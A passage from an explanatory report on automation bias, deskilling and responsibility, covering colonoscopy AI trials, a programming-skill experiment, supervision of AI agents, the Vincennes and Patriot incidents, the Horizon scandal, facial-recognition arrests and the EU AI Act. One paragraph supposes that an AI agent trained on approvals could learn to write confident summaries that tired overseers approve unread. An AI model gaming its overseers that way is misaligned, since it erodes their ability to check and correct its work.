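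A follow-up in Norway supports this reading. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had an AI tool, while they used it and after they stopped. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

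| | Before | With AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's unassisted rate changed significantly. For the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with a small lasting loss, but probably not one as large as the Polish drop. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so any harm may be temporary. However, the experienced Norwegians got no measurable benefit from the tool and may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

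*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a three-year Japanese study by Taishi Okumura and colleagues, also found no decline in doctors' performance in unassisted examinations. But doctors often improve over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. The colonoscopy studies give some evidence that doctors may perform worse on days without the AI, and little evidence that they permanently lose skill.

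### Learning a skill with AI

Bainbridge's later operators never had the skill. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether this could happen to programmers. In the study, 52 people, most of them experienced, had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar set of programming tools. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

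The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point scale and was not significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. Finding errors is also the skill a person needs to check a computer's work.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group and sorted most of its members by how they used the assistant:

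| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked only for code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Got code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

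People chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been better or keener programmers. The groups are also tiny. Random assignment supports only the overall result that people with AI learned less. The quiz measured what people had failed to learn, not the loss of something they already knew. It also came straight after the tasks, and some might have caught up with more practice.

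Other trials have found mixed effects of AI on learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The review also describes trials with 1,222 people in which AI improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. The harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints, while in Contractor and Reyes's experiment the gains went mainly to people who asked for explanations. This matches the pattern among the programmers. An employer can't tell whether a trainee is learning just from whether she completes the work or uses AI.

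### What people say about their own thinking

In a 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues, office professionals and other knowledge workers reported less mental effort when they used generative AI. Shen and Tamkin, who discuss the survey, note that such studies are observational and may not show what AI use causes.

Self-reports are good evidence of how work feels and what people believe they are doing, but much weaker evidence of lost ability. A clerk who says she thinks less about each file may have forgotten how to read one, or she may still be able to but choose to save effort, which is a reason to use a tool. If frequent users do worse on a test of critical thinking, the reason may be that people who dislike such thinking were keener to use AI from the start.

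People can also misjudge themselves. The pilots in the flight simulator remembered signs of a fire that they had never seen. Self-reports can still be informative. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the group without AI said it had learned more, and it also scored higher on the quiz. When Anthropic studied its own engineers, some worried about losing technical competence or the ability to supervise its AI model, Claude. An employer should treat such worries as a reason to test engineers' skills, but they don't show how much skill the engineers have lost.

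### What usage records can show

Companies that run chatbots have records of what people ask for. Anthropic (2026) let three outside groups design their own studies of Claude's use, each covering roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The group at Stanford examined which tasks people hand over. Researchers at Oxford studied how people feel while using Claude, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is estimating how much time it saves programmers.

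The Stanford researchers found that in over half of conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves. But the person set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations, and people usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it word for word.

These shares are approximate, because Claude itself classified the conversations and the researchers saw only the totals. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), the Stanford group's paper, reports that in an early check on a small public sample, an AI model's labels matched human ones 56 per cent of the time.

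Even perfect labels would show only that people delegated work, not whether they lost skill as a result. People were most likely to bring consequential work to Claude when they wanted professional guidance, especially on law or money. Someone who never knew how to read a contract loses no skill by asking for help with one, and may learn something. A lawyer who asks the same question every day might get worse at reading contracts, but the two people's conversations could look identical.

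Showing a loss requires testing the same person more than once with the AI switched off. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose a simple measure:

rate of change in skill = (later unaided score − earlier unaided score) ÷ time between the tests

Suppose two clerks each hand 60 per cent of their files to the software. Over two years, one clerk's score on an unaided test falls from 90 to 88 and the other's falls from 90 to 70. The second clerk's score falls ten times as fast, although their usage records are the same. To attribute the decline to the software, the office would also need to know how the scores of similar clerks without it had changed. Di Santi and Florida tested their measure only in a computer simulation, so they provide a way to look for deskilling but no evidence of how common it is.

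### Whether supervising AI agents makes people worse at it

People who use AI agents often have to approve some of the agents' steps. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this "oversight degrades the overseer". A supervisor has to follow a long plan that the agent carries out faster than she can read it. She tires of approving steps and starts to approve them automatically. Meanwhile, the agent does the work that would have kept her skills sharp, so she becomes less able to recognise a bad step even when she is paying attention.

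If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train an AI agent on them, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries that tired people approve quickly.

Mitchell and colleagues treat a supervisor's fatigue and her loss of knowledge together, but the two need different remedies. A break or a shorter shift can restore her attention, but not knowledge she has lost. For lost knowledge, they recommend regular work without AI. They also suggest testing her with planted errors.

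They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This is a good reason to expect supervision to be harder, but it doesn't show that ability declines. For evidence of decline, they rely partly on users' own accounts and on early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people writing essays with AI. The colonoscopy follow-ups suggest that a decline isn't inevitable. Their claim about fatigue is therefore better supported than their claim about lost skill, at least until someone tests supervisors of agents repeatedly over several years.

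### When giving up a skill is a sensible trade

People who use calculators may get worse at long division, but for most of them this doesn't matter. Shen and Tamkin give the similar example of accounting software, which let professionals spend less time on sums and more on tax strategy. Bainbridge also accepted that some human skills are unnecessary. If a plant can shut down simply and cheaply, it should do so automatically, and a failure that unfolds within seconds needs an automatic response because no operator could react in time.

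People can let calculators replace their skill at arithmetic because calculators are almost never wrong, even on unusual sums. Most mistakes come from pressing the wrong key, and people can often catch those with a rough estimate. An accountant who can no longer do long division can still judge whether an answer is plausible, and can see that a café did not earn £40 million last week.

The clerk's software, by contrast, makes mistakes, probably more often with unusual claimants, and she needs to know how to read a file to find them. If she gives up that skill, she can no longer check the software, and the errors she misses harm claimants. The loss is harder to reverse if all the clerks started work after the software arrived, because nobody is left to teach them.

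A trade can also fail because the tool isn't always available. Taken at face value, the Polish figures show unassisted detection falling from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. If AI raises detection to 34 per cent when it is on, the centres would have to use it in more than about half of examinations to find adenomas in more patients overall than before. Some hospitals easily exceed that. AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that about three-quarters of the doctors surveyed at American veterans' hospitals used AI in over 80 per cent of screening and surveillance colonoscopies. Detection rose there, although the researchers couldn't tell whether doctors found more of the dangerous growths. The trade may well be worthwhile for those hospitals if they have a plan for days when the system is down.

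The calculator reply is weakest when an employer lets workers lose a skill but still relies on them as a safeguard. Bainbridge described such a job as boring and very responsible, with no chance to acquire or keep the qualities that the responsibility requires. The benefits office should treat its clerks' signatures as a check only if it gives the clerks practice at reading files unaided. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift, and the office could similarly hide the flags on a few files every week. The clerks' decisions on those files would also show whether their judgement was getting worse.

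## Investigations of accidents and wrongful accusations

Investigators start from a known mistake and work backwards to find out what each person saw and did. They can study decisions with far more at stake than those in any experiment, sometimes with a second-by-second recording of the computer's data. Writers often cite these cases as examples of people trusting computers too much, and the evidence supports this for some of them. In the most famous case, though, the crew might have done better to trust the computer more.

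### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled flight to Dubai, over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship used Aegis, a system of radar and computers that tracks aircraft and directs missiles at them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the disaster as an example of relying too much on automated systems. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official inquiry and had the ship's data tapes, reached a different conclusion in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

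According to the tapes, Aegis tracked the airliner climbing steadily from take-off until the missiles hit. It received only a civilian code from the plane's transponder, the device that identifies an aircraft to radar operators. But the crew became convinced that an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving towards them.

The wrong identification began with a separate device for reading transponder codes. An operator selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport, and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The airliner's symbol moved across his screen, but the device kept receiving signals from the area around the airport. It briefly picked up a code that Iranian F-14s used, probably from a military aircraft on the ground, and the operator announced a possible F-14. This part of the case comes closest to automation bias, because the crew accepted a machine's reading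 without confirming it. The reading was probably genuine, but the crew mistakenly attributed it to the airliner.

The reports of a dive did not come from Aegis at all. As the plane came within about 15 nautical miles, an operator began calling out that it was losing height, although his own console must have shown the opposite. Several of the crew later remembered a descent that never happened:

| Distance from the ship | Altitude in the Aegis data | Altitude a crew member remembered |
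|---|---|---|
| 25 nautical miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 10 nautical miles | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |

Fogarty traced one memory of 7,800 feet to the plane's height as it fell, 33 seconds after it was already wreckage.

The officer who advised the captain on air defence passed on the reports of a dive without checking them. According to an account discussed earlier, the relevant screen was far from the people tracking the flight. But General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry, wrote that this officer could have checked the reports with a quick look at the console in front of him. The officer said that he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable, and that the data meant nothing to him.

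The crew had other evidence that the plane was harmless. It was flying inside a 20-mile-wide commercial air corridor, and the ship had a timetable that listed the flight. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a sailor checked the timetable but missed the flight, partly because the control room was dark, the plane had left 27 minutes late and Dubai was in a different time zone. One officer said it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge him. But the plane was also flying towards the ship from an airfield that F-14s used, and its pilot did not answer repeated radio warnings. The ship was also in the middle of a gun battle with Iranian boats.

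Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of a possible threat. He spent most of that time dealing with the boats and relied on what his officers told him about the plane. Fogarty judged that Aegis had performed excellently, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. By that account, the crew relied too little on the computer, because they ignored its correct output.

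The reviewers disagreed about how much this mattered. Crist thought the final report of a dive might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because a plane at 13,000 feet could still have attacked and Rogers had very little time to resolve his other doubts. If Crowe was right, a crew that read the altitude correctly might still have shot the airliner down. Fogarty found no negligence or culpable conduct. Crist issued a letter of censure to the air-defence officer, but the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn.

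The altitude reports have several possible explanations. Medical specialists who advised Fogarty thought stress had led the operator to distort the data unconsciously to fit the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Fogarty also allowed that the operator might have confused altitude with distance, which was decreasing. Cummings blames the display, which did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare readings in their heads. The ship's large screens could not show current altitude either, which helps explain why so few people noticed the error. But anyone who heard "7,800 feet" needed only one reading of nearly 13,000 to know something was wrong.

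Cox also suggests that a reused track number may have misled Rogers. Each aircraft on the screens had a track number, and the airliner's had changed from 4474 to 4131 early in its flight. Rogers asked about 4474, which the computer had since given to an American jet descending over the Gulf of Oman. His crew told him that 4474 was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. Fogarty's timeline gives this some support, since it records a crew member selecting a distant track 4474, with a speed of 448 knots, two minutes before the missiles hit. If Cox is right, the computer gave correct information about a different plane, and reusing the number was dangerous design. The reused number can't explain everything, because Rogers had announced his intention to fire before it appeared, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*.

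The same article criticises the inquiry for examining the last few minutes closely but ignoring how Rogers came to be short of time. His ship had spent half an hour chasing boats at high speed and had crossed into Iranian waters, which the public version of the report left out. The Navy also had a reason to clear Aegis of blame. According to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, its leaders had feared for weeks that the disaster would also end the controversial Aegis programme. These are good reasons to distrust the inquiry's verdict on Rogers, but weaker reasons to doubt that the plane was climbing, because the crew of another ship, the frigate USS Sides, saw it climb on their own radar.

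### The frigate that did not object

The Stanford Encyclopedia entry attributes over-trust in Aegis mostly to the captains of ships other than the Vincennes. It says two nearby warships had correctly identified the airliner, but their captains did not challenge the Vincennes because they assumed its crew had better information from Aegis. According to the official timeline, however, one of those ships, the USS Elmer Montgomery, never had the plane on its radar, so the entry's account could apply only to the other, the USS Sides.

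David Carlson, captain of the nearby USS Sides, judged the aircraft to be no threat. It was slow and climbing, it gave off no radar signals, and no F-14 had ever attacked a ship. He was astonished when Rogers, the captain of the Vincennes, announced that he would shoot. Carlson told the Naval Institute that he went through his reasons again and then thought, "He must know something I don't know." The Vincennes had the Aegis combat system and an intelligence team on board. A data link gave Carlson almost the same picture that Rogers had on his large screens, but he was still using it to look for his own mistake when the Vincennes fired.

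This resembles the strong form of automation bias that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, in which someone has contrary evidence but defers anyway. But Carlson had not seen any wrong output from Aegis. He deferred to another captain's conclusion, which he supposed Aegis had helped to produce, and partly to the people on that captain's ship. One of Carlson's officers remembered that the Vincennes always behaved "as though her picture was better", so her crew's manner may have influenced him as much as their equipment did.

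The evidence for what Carlson thought is also weaker than for what Aegis recorded. The Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes* quotes a 1989 article in which he regretted that he "did not think to push" for a new check of the plane's identity. The remark about Rogers knowing something more comes from a 1992 interview. The two accounts are compatible, but the first suggests that he forgot to object and the second that he decided to defer. Cox writes that Carlson had taken the plane for a civilian airliner, whereas Carlson himself described judging it a harmless F-14. Some of his crew said they had recognised a pilgrim flight about three minutes before the missiles hit and had told an officer, but the officer did not remember hearing it.

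### The Patriot batteries in Iraq

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three aircrew. Patriot combines radar, software and missiles to destroy incoming weapons. Its software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a report for the Army Research Laboratory, reports that American batteries engaged only eleven targets in the war, so 18 per cent of their engagements were against their own side.

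Software that is rarely wrong can still produce a high proportion of mistaken identifications when real targets are rare. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas Patriot was defending. The batteries shot down about one coalition flight in 20,000, but with so few real targets, those two mistakes made up nearly a fifth of the total. The flight rate is only a rough measure, because some flights never came near a battery and others passed several. Police get the same effect when many of the people they search for are not in the database.

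The operators had little else to check. Friendly aircraft carry equipment that answers an electronic challenge, but the Defense Science Board found that this equipment "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. In a third incident, the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. Patriot operators also had poor links to other radars, and a battery could be "very much alone". Cummings writes that operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. An operator who believed the label on the Tornado would have thought it was a missile heading for his own radar.

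It is hard to say who decided to fire, because the operating procedure was largely automatic and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Hawley describes a culture of "trusting the system without question" and training that consisted of rote drills. Earlier tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the operators' training did not cover this, and many users still believed that the system would not confuse a plane with a missile. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

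According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), some of the skills that officers needed to keep track of everything in the air "have atrophied" because training had concentrated on ballistic missiles for twelve years. This is better evidence of deskilling than a survey of worried staff, but the briefing gives no test scores, and the narrow training programme was as much a cause as the computer.

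Hawley concluded that the operators showed automation bias, but he warned against blaming them too much, because they had done what the Army taught them to do. His evidence about the conditions they worked under is strong. His evidence about what particular operators were thinking is weaker, because the general who commissioned the work wanted to know how the Army had reached a point where such incidents were "almost inevitable", rather than another dissection of the incidents themselves. The Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. Even an unbiased operator might have let the system fire, given ten seconds and no reliable way to identify the aircraft.

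Both Hawley and the board recommended giving operators more control, but that could weaken the defence against missiles. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi missiles, at least eight of them successfully, and none did any damage. The automatic procedure was meant for heavy missile attacks, in which an operator who paused to check each target could let a missile through.

### Horizon and the sub-postmasters

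Most British post offices are small businesses run by self-employed sub-postmasters. From 1999 the Post Office required them to keep their accounts on Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu. Horizon recorded each sale, payment and delivery of cash, and calculated how much money the branch should have. If the sub-postmaster counted less than that, Horizon reported a shortfall.

The Post Office generally treated a shortfall as the sub-postmaster's debt. Many paid from their savings. Others signed accounts they knew did not balance because they saw no other way to keep the branch open, which exposed them to charges of false accounting. The Post Office also accused sub-postmasters of theft and fraud. It investigated them and brought many of the prosecutions itself, with Horizon's figures as the main evidence that any money was missing.

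A sub-postmaster could not tell whether Horizon's figures were right by recounting the cash. Suppose that a branch receives £2,000 and Horizon records the delivery twice. Its cash balance for the branch is then £2,000 too high. The sub-postmaster counts the notes correctly and finds a £2,000 shortfall, as she would if an assistant had stolen the money. Her count is good evidence of how much is in the safe, but she has only Horizon's figure for how much should be there.

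To show that the computer was wrong, a sub-postmaster needed the detailed record of every entry, the list of known faults and a log of any changes that Fujitsu's staff had made from outside the branch. Fujitsu and the Post Office controlled those records. She could print some reports in her branch, but they came from the system she was trying to test. In court, she also faced a legal presumption that the computer had been working properly. Sub-postmasters were in the position of a benefits clerk who has no files, such as a letter from a claimant's employer, to check the computer against, except that they were also the people under suspicion.

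The people who decided to prosecute could have obtained more evidence. In 2019 a High Court judge found that faults in Horizon had caused false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely. Two years later the Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or to disclose what it knew.

A public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its final report in July 2025, covering compensation and the human cost, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025). The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* gives the volume's main figures. About 1,000 people were wrongfully prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015. At least 59 people contemplated suicide, and Williams found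 a "real possibility" that 13 took their own lives because of what had happened to them.

The harm went beyond the convictions, because a sub-postmaster could lose her savings or her business without ever going to court. In the Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*, its chair, Nigel Railton, reported payments of more than £1.2 billion to 9,100 people, an average of about £132,000 each. About nine times as many people had received money as had been convicted. Railton wrote this before a January 2026 deadline for new claims under one of the schemes, so the totals may since have risen.

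Horizon is the clearest case of missing independent evidence, but it is a poor example of automation bias among a computer's users, because many sub-postmasters never believed its figures. Some Post Office investigators may have trusted Horizon too much, at least at first. But Williams was satisfied that both senior and junior employees "knew or at the least should have known" that it could make errors, according to Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”*. Employees who should have known but didn't might have been biased or careless, while any who knew and still told a court that the figures were reliable were hiding the computer's faults.

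The inquiry's later work covers who knew what and when, and how the Post Office gathered and presented its evidence. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* reported that the rest of the findings could not appear before September 2026, and that police were waiting for them before recommending criminal charges.

### Two arrests after facial recognition

In July 2025, US marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother, at her home in Tennessee. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, wanted her for bank fraud, although she had never been to the state. According to Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*, police identified her after facial recognition software matched her face to that of a woman filmed using a fake military identity card to withdraw large sums of money.

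An officer compared the film with Lipps's driving licence and the photographs on her social media accounts. He seems to have approved the arrest on that basis, and police cited the match as grounds for it in a sworn statement. The officer's check was not independent, because the software had picked Lipps for her resemblance to the suspect, and other photographs of her were likely to show the same resemblance. Asking where she had been at the time of the fraud would have tested the match without relying on her appearance.

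Lipps's bank records placed her in Tennessee, buying cigarettes, at the time of the fraud. She spent about four months in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to North Dakota. Her lawyer eventually asked for the records, and the jail released her on 24 December, about five months after her arrest. By then she could not pay her bills, and she lost her house, her car and her dog.

Nobody has published an independent finding about the case comparable to Fogarty's on the Vincennes. The court dismissed the charges, but prosecutors can bring them again. Fargo's police chief, David Zibolski, said that prosecutors had agreed there was enough evidence to charge her, and that "the system isn't perfect". He also said his department did not own facial recognition software but could use federal systems. The software's maker and acceptance threshold are not known, so the arrest cannot be attributed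 to a lax setting.

The officer may have shown automation bias by giving the match too much weight, or he may have honestly compared two similar faces and got it wrong, as many volunteers do without a computer. His failure to find out where Lipps had been is easier to judge. Unlike an operator in a control room, he had more than seconds to decide, and requesting bank records would have been a small burden compared with months in jail.

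In England, police wrongly arrested Alvi Choudhury in January 2026 after a facial recognition match. Thames Valley Police said its officers had made their own visual assessment. If so, they did not simply accept the software's match, and they share responsibility for the mistake. But the statement does not show that they had independent evidence, because looking at the face again only repeated the software's comparison. Establishing whether he had been near the crime required other evidence, such as phone, travel or work records, and checking it before the arrest would have protected him far better than checking it afterwards. As with Lipps, there is no evidence that the threshold caused the error.

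### What case reports cannot show

These investigations cannot establish how often people wrongly rely on computers, because the errors that operators catch do not lead to public inquiries. Suppose that operators receive 100 wrong alerts, catch 90 and act on the other 10, with disastrous results. An investigator who studies the ten disasters will find over-reliance in every one, although the operators caught most of the errors. Similarly, the figure of 1,000 Horizon convictions shows terrible harm, but it does not show what share of the shortfalls were false.

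Studying only disasters can also teach the wrong lesson. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake, and the Stark never fired at it. The Navy then made it clear to its captains that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Fogarty listed the Stark attack among the reasons why Rogers fired on the airliner a year later. The attack had encouraged other captains to fire sooner, but if a captain had correctly held fire, there would have been no accident to investigate.

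Hindsight makes missed evidence look more obvious than it was. A reader of Fogarty's report already knows that the plane was an airliner, so the altitude figures stand out. Crowe estimated that the crew had 20 to 30 seconds between the first report of a dive and the decision to fire, while guns were firing and books were falling off the desks. Those conditions are a good defence for people who failed to work out the truth, but a weaker one for the officer who could have checked his own screen. Investigators who had months to request Horizon's records or a woman's bank statements have no such defence.

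The cases agree with the experiments in some respects. The pilots in the flight simulator remembered signs of fire that they had never seen, and the Vincennes crew remembered a dive that never happened. Both are reasons to check testimony against recorded data wherever possible. Adding people helped as little on the Vincennes as in Skitka's crews, since three other operators supported the false report of a dive and may not have reached that view independently. The Patriot operators had the kind of training expected to produce complacency. The arrests fit the finding that people struggle to reject the lookalikes that software selects.

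Other causes explain at least as much as automation bias does. The crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries were rushed, though Captain Rogers had created some of his own time pressure and the Patriot's designers had built haste into the procedure. The Post Office had money and its reputation to protect, and it recovered supposed debts from the same people whose complaints could have exposed Horizon's faults. Better training for Horizon's users would not have solved that problem, because many sub-postmasters already doubted the system and needed records that the Post Office and Fujitsu would not give them.

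## How observers, courts and laws assign responsibility to users

Investigators can establish what a user saw and did, but other people usually decide whether to hold her responsible. Researchers have studied how the public makes that decision by asking volunteers to act as jurors in fictional lawsuits.

### Overruling the computer attracts more blame

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues with more than 1,300 members of the public. In one case, a radiologist failed to detect bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, which delayed treatment, and the patient died. The researchers randomly varied what the mock jurors read about AI. These are the shares who sided with the patient:

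| What jurors read | Brain case | Chest case |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed the problem | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, with its error rate | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found the problem | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, with its error rate | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Jurors put the most blame on the radiologist who overruled a correct computer. They blamed the radiologist who agreed with a wrong computer about as much as one who worked without a computer.

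This is partly reasonable, because a radiologist who dismisses a correct warning had evidence that a colleague without AI did not have. That evidence is weaker when more of the AI's warnings are false. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans and 90 of the flags are false. A radiologist who dismisses the 90 false flags and one real bleed has judged 99 of the 100 flags correctly, but the jury hears only about the bleed. Jurors who learned the AI's error rate were more lenient, as AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* also reports.

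A second experiment, described in AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, tested two versions of the same brain case on 282 mock jurors. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, and found no bleeding. In the other, the radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the flag and found no bleeding either time. In the first version, 74.7 per cent of jurors sided with the patient, compared with 52.9 per cent in the second. AuntMinnie says the first radiologist seemed to rubber-stamp the AI's finding, but both radiologists rejected it. Jurors seem to have wanted signs of careful, independent work. Because the second radiologist also looked twice, the experiment can't show whether forming an opinion first would have been enough on its own.

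In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia and colleagues asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose patient had come to harm. According to HealthExec, each person read one of four scenarios, in which an AI recommended either standard or nonstandard care and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants judged the doctor less liable for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended nonstandard care, rejecting the advice did not similarly reduce the doctor's perceived liability. A replication with doctors as participants found the same pattern, although the doctors were more lenient.

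In these experiments, professionals were usually safer going along with the computer, which gives doctors a reason to act on flags they believe are false. Patients would then have more unnecessary tests. Penn State's account of the second radiology experiment mentions the anxiety and discomfort that follow-up care causes patients, and its cost to everyone else.

Real juries might decide differently because they hear from expert witnesses and argue with each other, while these volunteers read a short description and answered alone. The radiology experiments also did not include a case in which a radiologist followed a false flag and harmed a healthy patient, so they provide little evidence about blame for commission errors.

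### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. The title refers to the front of a car, which has the opposite function of protecting the driver by crumpling in a crash.

One of Madeleine Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. The plane's angle then became so extreme that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped giving the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning started again. News reports focused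 on the pilots' confusion. Airbus had already recognised the problem with the sensors and begun replacing them, but not on this plane.

Certification rules can make such a result more likely. Elish explains that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, only the pilot counts as having malfunctioned under the official categories.

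Elish doesn't think operators are blamed every time. After the Therac-25 radiation overdoses, reporters blamed the computer. The operators could have known about the overdoses only from patients who felt pain, and months of inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault before the public heard about the accidents.

The mock-jury results only partly fit Elish's idea. If people generally blamed the nearest human to protect the machine, jurors should have put extra blame on a radiologist whose AI also missed the bleed, and they did not. Medical Economics quotes the management researcher Shefali Patil, who argues that AI is "shifting liability onto physicians". The experiments support this when the AI was right and the doctor overruled it, but not when both were wrong. The radiologists could also examine the scans themselves, so they had much more control than the operators Elish describes. The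 jurors judged only the radiologist and did not divide blame between her and the AI's maker. Elish also writes about public perceptions, not legal liability.

Edmond Awad and colleagues published a closer test in 2020. People read about invented crashes in which a human and a computer shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one had made a mistake, people blamed that one more. When both had made mistakes, they blamed the computer less than they otherwise would. This supports a limited version of the crumple zone idea, in which a human error distracts people from a technical one.

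Both machine and human error contributed to a crash in Arizona in 2018, when an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road. The software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's automatic braking. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She bore some of the blame, because she could easily have checked the road herself. But she did not cause the software's failure or disable the automatic braking, and the people responsible for those faults faced no criminal charge.

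### What the EU AI Act requires

Legislators can give duties to people other than the operator before anything goes wrong. The European Union's AI Act does this for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in education, credit, public services and policing. Article 14 names automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe it is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias.

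The text is in the European Commission's *Article 14*. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system, must supply it in a way that enables the people who oversee it to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of their possible tendency to rely on it automatically or too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
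- intervene or stop it safely.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation that uses the system, called the deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article imposes a duty on the overseer. If the Act applied to the benefits office, the software company would have to build a system that people can oversee, and the office would have to give the clerk the training and power to overrule it. Whether she must answer for a particular mistake would depend on other law and her contract.

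Laux and Ruschemeier criticise this division because the Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties, although the deployer controls many of its causes, such as workload. They argue that deployers should also have to address the causes they control. This is sensible, since a software company cannot control how many files an office gives a clerk each day.

Laux and Ruschemeier also worry that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to display a warning. The simulator experiments suggest that a warning would achieve little, since even training about automation bias made no difference to professional aircrews. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the law should require measures that work, because Article 14 requires effective oversight.

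Proving a breach would still be difficult. One wrong decision rarely shows bias, and people sometimes disagree about which decision was right. Suppose a hiring system selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, below the 80 per cent the provider chose as its test of fairness, but a reviewer could reasonably consider the process fair. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of work. If time stamps showed that a clerk approved forty flags in ten minutes, an expert could conclude that she had not read the files without knowing what she was thinking.

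A provider might also protect itself by designing software that constantly warns that its outputs may be wrong, so that overseers overrule it more often. The deployer and the people it makes decisions about would be harmed when overseers rejected correct outputs.

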